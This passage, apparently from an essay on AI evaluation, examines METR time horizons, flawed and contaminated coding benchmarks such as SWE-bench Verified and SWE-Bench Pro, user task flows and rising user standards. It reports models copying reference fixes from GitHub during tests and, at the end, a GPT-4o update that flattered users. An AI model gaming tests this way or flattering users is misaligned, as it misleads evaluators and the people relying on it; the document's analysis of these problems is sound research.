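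METR fits the curve to the whole suite, which had 170 tasks at the time, so the 14 tasks did not determine the estimates alone. Results on shorter and longer tasks also help to locate the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. But these distant tasks help only if the curve has the right shape, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example of what happens when it doesn't. A METR researcher altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were better than the real ones, yet the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

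In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

The new mix of tasks also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 had dropped by 35 and 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 had risen by 55 percent, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

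Within weeks the larger suite was also too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so METR had no failures on longer tasks to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR calculates its intervals by repeating the analysis on random samples of its tasks. A sample that omits the few long tasks a model failed will produce a very long horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to 8 hours or 20.

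When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same change shifted most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The most likely explanation is that the new model was unusually good at this type of work. That is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the 12-hour figure would have thought it was much broader.

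### What the time horizon can still show

Task length is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model needs only a small improvement to get through that whole stretch. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

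The long-run trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on November 29, 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This is because, if METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

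An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious, because it would stretch or shrink the recent part of the chart. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper relays a colleague's related concern that, where human times are missing, wrong estimates for the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The chart is therefore good evidence that horizons have grown by orders of magnitude since 2019, but weaker evidence that growth has recently sped up.

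In the same list, the researcher writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. Horizons also vary widely by type of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

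Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to prepare. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR nevertheless published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, the added tasks should take people far longer than the original ones, and some of the models' abilities are still growing exponentially.

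The update also covers work that a program can't grade, and Newsroom America describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding more long programming tasks would not have revealed either weakness. The old suite had too few items at the top of its range and none that tested this kind of judgement.

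### Mean, median or worst case

A rare item deserves a large weight when failing it causes a large loss. Suppose a company lets an agent pay 1,000 invoices. Each correct payment saves $2 of staff time, and a wrong one costs $5,000. An agent that gets 99.9 percent right makes one mistake, which leaves the company about $3,000 worse off than if it had done the work by hand. One failure here should count 2,500 times as much as one success, so the 99.9 percent score is misleading.

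This is the best defence of SWE-fficiency's harsh scoring, and Chen and colleagues accept that strong penalties suit some users. But the penalties don't match the harm done. Because the benchmark treats a broken program as an unchanged one, the penalty depends on how much faster the expert made it. Breaking a program that the expert made twice as fast carries a penalty of one extra unit, and breaking one that the expert made 1,000 times faster carries a penalty of 999, though the harm to someone who relies on the program could be the same. The floor is also arbitrary. In the example of 497 matches and one failure, a floor of 0.01 would have given a score of 0.83 instead of 0.33.

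The choice of summary should depend on what a user does with the results. The table below compares that agent (A) with agent B, whose programs all take twice as long to run as the expert's. The figures are running times relative to the expert's, so lower is better.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.0 | Someone who runs every program and pays for the total time |
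| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 | A developer who times each change and discards the bad ones |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 2.0 | An operator who can't check the changes and for whom one stalled program is a disaster |

A mean is the right summary when losses from individual results add up and the user has to accept every result. Its weights should then reflect how often each kind of task occurs and how much depends on it. This usually rules out equal weights and weights that are only a by-product of the scoring formula.

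A median describes the typical task. It suits people who can recognise a bad result and do without it, since a terrible result then does them little more harm than a mediocre one. But an agent that matches the expert on 51 percent of tasks and fails the rest has the same median as one that matches the expert on all of them, so a reader also needs to know what share of tasks the agent completed to an acceptable standard.

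For unattended work with serious consequences, the worst results matter most. The single worst item is a poor measure of them, because it may be a fluke and a longer test will usually turn up something worse. Gans suggests reporting the worst group of similar tasks alongside the mean. Another option is to set a limit on the failure rate and test whether the model stays below it, but this takes many items. A model that fails 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. The METR researcher similarly estimates that a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. Grading errors would have to affect far fewer than 1 percent of those tasks, or every model would appear to miss the target.

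METR's 50 percent horizon tracks progress but is a poor guide to what someone can safely delegate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How reliable the model is for a particular user therefore depends on which group their work falls into. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. Taken literally, the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches that level only for tasks of about one minute, but METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability and does not publish figures for it.

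Users can choose how to summarize a benchmark's results only if the benchmark publishes them item by item. Chen and colleagues could recalculate the GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings because both leaderboards do this. They had to leave SWE-Perf out of that part of the audit because it had released no comparable results.

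## What the last points on an ageing benchmark measure

Once a leading model solves three quarters of a benchmark, further gains have to come from the remaining tasks. Some of these are hard, but others have graders that reject correct answers, so a model can pass only by luck or by knowing something the task doesn't mention. As scores rise, these flawed tasks make up a larger share of those still unsolved. OpenAI endorsed two coding benchmarks and later dropped both, largely because of flaws it found in tasks that models were failing.

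### Why OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024, because the original SWE-bench made models look worse than they were. In one task, a user had complained that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. To remove such tasks, 93 Python developers rated 1,699 of the benchmark's issues. Three developers rated each issue, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it, which removed 68.3 percent of the issues. GPT-4o had scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and scored 33.2 percent on the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept.

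OpenAI also used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one of several tests for whether a model had reached the Medium level of risk for autonomy. For this purpose, a score that is too low is probably worse than one that is too high, because a model could reach that level unnoticed. Besides faulty tests, the choice of harness could also make a score too low. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 percent depending on the harness.

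### What was left at 80 percent

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the total) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had serious faults.

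In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests enforced details of the original fix. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs in one pull request. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven had various other problems.

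Other researchers have since used automated auditors to find similar faults. The auditor described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) flagged both of these examples without access to OpenAI's post. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks, and flagged a task when both models' answers indicated that its tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the good ones.

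It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, and the flags were concentrated among tasks that agents fail. Aggarwal and Hu compared the flags with the 30 best public submissions to the leaderboard. The flags covered 5 percent of the tasks that at least 90 percent of these submissions had solved and 85 percent of the tasks that none had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks. Of these, 61 percent passed. Counting them as solved would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission, or up to 12 points, twice what the leading models had gained in six months. Some of these passes are surely undeserved, since looser tests can also accept wrong patches. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. The gap between 29 and 61 percent still suggests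 that the strict tests had considerably understated the models' real ability.

### How the models knew the answers

A model that has memorized the original fix can meet a requirement that the task description leaves out. OpenAI first suspected that its own models had memorized fixes when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new parameter named exactly edit_only, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

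OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting information about the task from the other model. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model.

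All three models had memorised details of some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file that the fix had changed and quoted a comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the new code when given only the task's identifier. In the GPT-5.2 example, the hint said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of the fix from that, but GPT-5.2 also produced the check for a missing password, which is in the real fix and not in the hint. It put the new lines slightly too early in the function.

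This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but much weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores. OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks. GPT-5 also had the solution and was searching for prompts that would make a model recall it, so a model taking the test normally may recall less. OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say by how much.

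### A rough ceiling

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best model, at 80.9 percent, would then have been about 14 tasks short of the maximum.

The 362 tasks outside the audit probably don't lower the 83.6 percent ceiling. Some must be flawed too, but o3 solved them consistently, so a model can evidently pass them. The reviewers may have missed faults in the 56 audited tasks they cleared, which would bring the ceiling down. A larger error makes the ceiling too low, because a flawed task can still be passable. If the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82 flawed ones, the ceiling is at least 449 out of 500, or 89.8 percent. The 83.6 percent figure is better read as the score of a model that solves every sound task and has no luck or inside knowledge on the flawed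 ones.

The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent amounts to 30 tasks, about as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. Those flawed tasks could account for the whole gain, so we can't tell from the total score whether the models had become better programmers. The gain may also have come from sound tasks, since some were still unsolved and earlier models may have already passed some of the flawed ones.

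### The successor

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which built it, had tried to avoid both problems by taking the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences and having experts clarify vague issues. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, and Scale AI hoped this would deter AI developers from training on the tasks. When OpenAI tested SWE-Bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution from memory.

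The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, five months after its recommendation, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents built on Codex investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent.

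| Fault | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce one way of writing the solution | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer | Correct solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow the instructions fail |

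The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. The agents and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1 percent (about 30).

### Passes on broken tasks

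A score of 80.3 percent is about 587 passes. If the engineers were right, only 731 − 249 = 482 tasks were sound. Even a model that passed every sound task would therefore have needed

587 − 482 = 105

passes on broken ones, 18 percent of its total. With the agents' lower count there are 531 sound tasks, and the minimum is 56. The real number is probably higher, because each sound task that the model failed means one more pass on a broken task.

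Low-coverage tests could explain some of these passes, since they let incomplete work through. But even if the model passed all 69 tasks in that group, at least 36 passes remain on tasks where the tests or instructions made it harder for a correct solution to pass. Using the agents' figures, 26 remain. A model could earn such a pass honestly by studying the project's habits and guessing what its developers would have done, which is a skill maintainers value. It could also have remembered the fix or looked it up.

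Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes amount to almost 16 points on a 731-task benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models were copying answers from the projects' own change histories. The Decoder reports that after the test was replaced, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

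### Why METR found so few wrong rejections

A study published two weeks after the first audit seems to contradict it. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review agents' code, including 31 patches that the automated grader had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7 percent). METR took this as a sign that such errors were rare.

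The two samples are very different. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. Its 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, which is the fairer figure to compare with METR's. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a secondary check, so they were not a random sample either. The sample is also small. Even a random sample with one error in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 percent.

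The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject some correct solution. METR's maintainers judged individual patches, and would reject a wrong one even if the tests were unfair. They were strict, too, and rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The 3.7 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tests are fair on the hardest tasks, and the 59.4 percent figure is weak evidence about typical tasks.

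### The makers' reply

OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified with the creators of SWE-bench, so in its first audit it was partly judging its own work. Scale AI and Reflection AI, another AI company, responded to the audit of SWE-Bench Pro by releasing a second version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They repaired or discarded many more tasks than OpenAI had counted as broken, but in 228 of the repaired tasks the main problem was the grading set-up or the environment.

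When the tests required something the instructions left out, the team usually added it to the instructions. If the missing detail was an accident of how the original developers had written their code, stating it would have given the solution away, so the team dropped the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to write a passing solution from the new text alone. The team also cut off agents' internet access, except for the connection to the model, and graded their patches on a clean machine.

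Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the repaired benchmark, all but four tasks. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which had defeated every system they tried on the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Much of the apparent difficulty near the top came from missing information. However, the result doesn't cleanly measure ability that the old version hid, because Opus 5 is newer than the models behind the 80.3 percent score, and blocking the internet during the test cannot remove solutions that a model saw in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

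The repaired benchmark can no longer rank the strongest models, and its makers say small score differences among them do not reflect differences in capability. They recommend it for comparing cheaper systems, whose scores still range from 87 to 97.5 percent, and the cost of solving the same tasks. Scores for all the tested systems vary more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9 to 98 percent.

### What remains of the earlier gains

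Broken tasks make small late gains far more doubtful than large early ones. The rise from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro was a gain of about 417 tasks. Even if the first model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the last passed all of them, the last would still have solved 338 sound tasks, against 170 for the first. At least 168 of the extra passes must therefore have been on sound tasks. That figure is not a minimum for the gain in ability, because copied and remembered answers can inflate results on sound tasks too. The six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was a gain of 30 tasks, all of which could be among the 82 flawed ones.

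The effect on rankings is less clear. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9 percent and some models changed places. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found unstated requirements in a quarter of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Removing the affected tests did not change the overall ranking, even though those tests had favoured agents that reproduce the original developers' names for things. A wide lead should usually survive such corrections. A lead of two or three points is doubtful even on sound tasks, because Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change scores by more than the margin between top models.

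Outsiders could settle part of this by recalculating old scores on the sound tasks alone, but OpenAI has not said which tasks it judged broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to this omission and argues that every published score should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra also notes that developers still advertise scores that they qualify in footnotes. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a SWE-Bench Pro score and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

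The same uncertainty affects safety decisions, for which OpenAI still uses coding scores. Strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI now favours private tests specially written by experts, but outsiders can't check these for faults. When it launched GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1 percent on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE. Ganhotra points out that the company disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted.

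## Whether tests match what users ask for and expect

Even if every task in SWE-Bench Pro were sound, the benchmark would test an unusual way of working with a coding agent. The agent receives one long, detailed description, writes its code, and passes or fails. Programmers at work often start with a vaguer request, ask questions as they go, and then want something else.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) of JetBrains, a maker of programming software, measured the difference. They analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside the company's editors. A language model sorted the engineers' roughly 14,000 messages into 16 types of request, such as fixing a bug, planning a change or running a command.

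The researchers describe any collection of sessions by its "task flow", which consists of three distributions: how many messages each session contains, how common each type of request is, and how often one type follows another. The third captures the order of requests, which affects the agent's work. An agent asked for a plan and then a feature does different work from one asked for the feature first and then the plan.

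About half of the sessions had only one message, and a third had three or more. First messages averaged 31 words and later ones 16 to 19, so engineers did not explain everything at the start. Their requests were also of different types from those in the benchmark.

| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Engineers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
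| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

In the longer sessions, about one message in six was a question, either about programming in general or about how the project's code worked. A benchmark that grades only the final code doesn't measure how well a model answers these questions.

The labels are rough. Three language models that classified the same 100 sessions agreed on 76 percent of labels on average, and nobody checked the labels against human ones. Mislabelling could explain small differences between types, but probably not the gap between 94 percent and 45 percent for features and fixes.

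JetBrains' users are not typical of all programmers either. When Slinko and colleagues classified three public collections of coding sessions, each had a different task flow, and requests to run commands dominated one collection. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that designers should state which users their benchmark is meant for and when the measurements were made.

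### Rebuilding a benchmark to match

Writing a new benchmark for every group of users would be expensive, so Slinko and colleagues reuse SWE-Bench Pro. They keep each project's code, the requested change and the tests, and replace only the conversation. A language model splits the task description into three messages that together contain every original requirement. The researchers then add as many as three questions about how the project's code behaves. Each question has a hidden reference answer and a script that proves the answer can be found in the code. They could use 700 of the 731 public tasks, and added questions to 255 of them.

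To measure how closely the result matches real sessions, they calculate

S = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

for each of the three distributions, where P comes from the engineers' sessions and Q from the benchmark. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The alignment score is the geometric mean of the three results, multiplied by 100:

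alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_order)^(1/3)

Splitting the descriptions gives a score of 59.6, and adding well-placed questions raises it to 77.8. The original benchmark scores 0 because all its tasks have one message, and it was compared only with sessions of three or more. This makes S_length 0, and the overall score is a product that includes S_length. The original would have scored above 0 if the comparison had included single-message sessions.

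S_type scores in the 0.70s also sound better than they are. Suppose we sort requests into two groups: features and fixes, and everything else. If the first group makes up 94 percent of a benchmark's tasks but only 45 percent of users' requests, S_type is still 0.77.

Four models attempted the rebuilt benchmark's tasks, both with the full description and with it split across a conversation. Splitting the description roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, but these changes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The pilot had only three runs per condition and no significance tests, so it can't show that a more realistic conversation changes which model looks best. The benchmark also covers only a few types of request. Nobody has a reliable way to grade a plan or a code review automatically, so it still leaves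 out some of the requests that require the most judgement.

The drawback of matching a test closely to real use is that it will include too few rare requests. If one message in 1,000 asks the agent to delete data, a benchmark of 2,100 messages that matches real use will contain about two such requests, too few to estimate how often the agent makes a disastrous mistake. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing dangerous commands and security reviews separately, with enough tasks of each kind and a score of their own. Gans's advice to weight errors by their stakes as well as their frequency supports the same approach.

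### Everyday work that benchmarks left out

Coding has many benchmarks. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) looked for common uses of AI that had none. They drew on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers and on four million prompts to Claude, which Anthropic had matched to a list of occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts. Miller and Tang sorted these tasks by hand into six kinds of work, often placing one task under several.

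When the tasks were weighted by use, technical help was relevant to 65 percent of them and reviewing work to 59 percent. Data structuring, such as converting a list of references from one citation style to another, was relevant to only 4 percent. The researchers checked the benchmarks that leading developers reported, searched more widely for others, and found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or for data structuring.

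*What are people actually doing with AI?*, Miller's University of Sydney article about the study, drops the qualification and says that no existing benchmark tested either one. That claim was too strong even in 2025. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for editing office files, cites a 2024 test of spreadsheet work.

The gap has narrowed since then. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) covers eight editorial tasks, including reference formatting, which is almost exactly Miller and Tang's example. *CLFEC* (2026) tests the correction of language and factual errors in Chinese professional writing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) contains 2,125 editing tasks from 52 fields of work. *EvoCowork* (2026) contains 240 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The best system scored only 42 overall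 and 31 on tasks that combine several kinds of file.

These tests don't quite refute Miller and Tang, whose claim was about wide adoption. A new benchmark guides customers only once developers report scores on it. Most of the new tests also concentrate on edits with a checkable result, whereas reviewing includes telling someone that an email is too blunt. The tasks in *WordEval* (2026), which tests editing in Microsoft Word, are meant to cover the program's features, not to match how often people use them. The paper warns against reading its scores as expected accuracy in ordinary work.

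Benchmarks can also cover the right subject but contain the wrong sort of question. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations between people and language models. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while people more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

### When the right answer changes during the task

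A benchmark could contain exactly the requests people make and still grade the answers by a standard those people don't hold. Answers can also go out of date, and users may not know what they want until they see some of it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser while its user watches and steers. They used it to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes, and work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and then to run a task of their own.

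Several participants changed their goal after seeing a partial or complete result. Some wanted extra dishes once they had seen the menu, and others wanted the output in a different format. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that five were enough. The researchers had to adjust their definition of success to match these changes.

The aquarium task had no single right answer. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. All three are reasonable, but most agent benchmarks store only one answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that where several answers were defensible, the one stored in the benchmark they drew on for their later studies tended to be whichever took the least effort. For a question about shipping costs, the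 stored answer was the cost of sending the parcel to a non-home address, because choosing a home address meant ticking another box. An agent that ticked the box for a customer at home would be marked wrong.

A sample of twelve people from one company can show that goals shift, but not how often. Some of these changes are also better described as new requests that leave the original goal unchanged, such as adding a side dish to a pizza order. A benchmark could test these by sending the agent another message, as the rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro does, but its messages are fixed in advance and can't respond to what the agent has just done. Other benchmarks use a second model to play the user. This allows for changes of mind, but two agents may face different conversations, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

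### Summaries that readers preferred to the answer key

Stored answers failed more completely in an older case, news summarization around 2022. Researchers usually scored a summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) found that readers overwhelmingly preferred summaries by GPT-3, which had received only an instruction, to those by models trained on thousands of reference summaries. Yet GPT-3 scored lower on overlap with the references. The reader preferences and overlap scores came from different sets of articles, so they don't conflict over the same summaries, but later work found the same pattern.

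Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, examined a standard dataset in which each reference summary was the opening sentence of a BBC article. Their raters judged only 37 percent of those references faithful to the rest of the article, compared with 97 percent of the summaries by a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. A model whose summaries resembled the references more closely could easily be a worse summariser.

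Readers' tastes may not have changed. The references were poor from the start, but this mattered less while researchers were comparing models that had all learned to imitate them. On the study's other dataset, overlap was still a fair guide in 2024 for comparing large language models with each other. It failed when researchers compared those models with systems trained on the references, much as unequal preparation distorts rankings on multiple-choice tests.

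Replacing the references still left raters without a shared standard. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for better summaries, and raters judged these about equal to the model's on average. But each rater consistently preferred either the writers' summaries or the model's.

### Whether users' standards rise as models improve

There is little direct evidence that people expect more from AI every year. Most ratings come from a single point in time or from products that keep changing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI assistant users, still lists the link between benchmark gains and user satisfaction as a question for future research.

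The best evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The paper analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and pick one, declare a tie or mark both as bad. It includes only the 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which neither model had changed since its release.

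They picture each voter as having a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the two answers have qualities a and b, the voter rejects both when

max(a, b) < r

and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose that the answers rate 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 chooses the first. If the same voter's threshold rises to 7, both answers fail, although the first is still better than the second.

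When people compared the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs compared often in both years, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. People became harder to satisfy but kept preferring the same models, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more robust than scores.

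The same voters gave harsher verdicts over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the trend. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after the researchers allowed for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty. These checks are limited because the records contain no prompt text and identify voters by network address, which several people may share. Visitors to a site for comparing models may also follow AI more closely than most users.

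The study shows that people judged unchanged models more harshly over time, but it is an inference that better models caused this. The novelty of chatbots may have worn off, for example, which could produce a similar trend even if progress had stopped. The researchers checked whether people judged more harshly just after seeing a strong model and found that they didn't. They had expected this, since one more answer would hardly move a standard built up over months, but the result leaves the inference without direct support. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since.

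Whatever the cause, the benchmark score of an unchanged model stays the same while q(r), its success rate by users' own standard, falls. Improvement can go unnoticed for the same reason. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against an average model from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of all votes on the site at the start and 20.6 percent at the end. Companies that track user ratings can correct for the drift by having people rate a few old, unchanged models at the same time. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each model's results using votes on the others, the average rise shrank from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

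### What user ratings miss

Because stored answers can be wrong and expectations change, evaluators could rely on users' judgments instead. OpenAI came close to doing that in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

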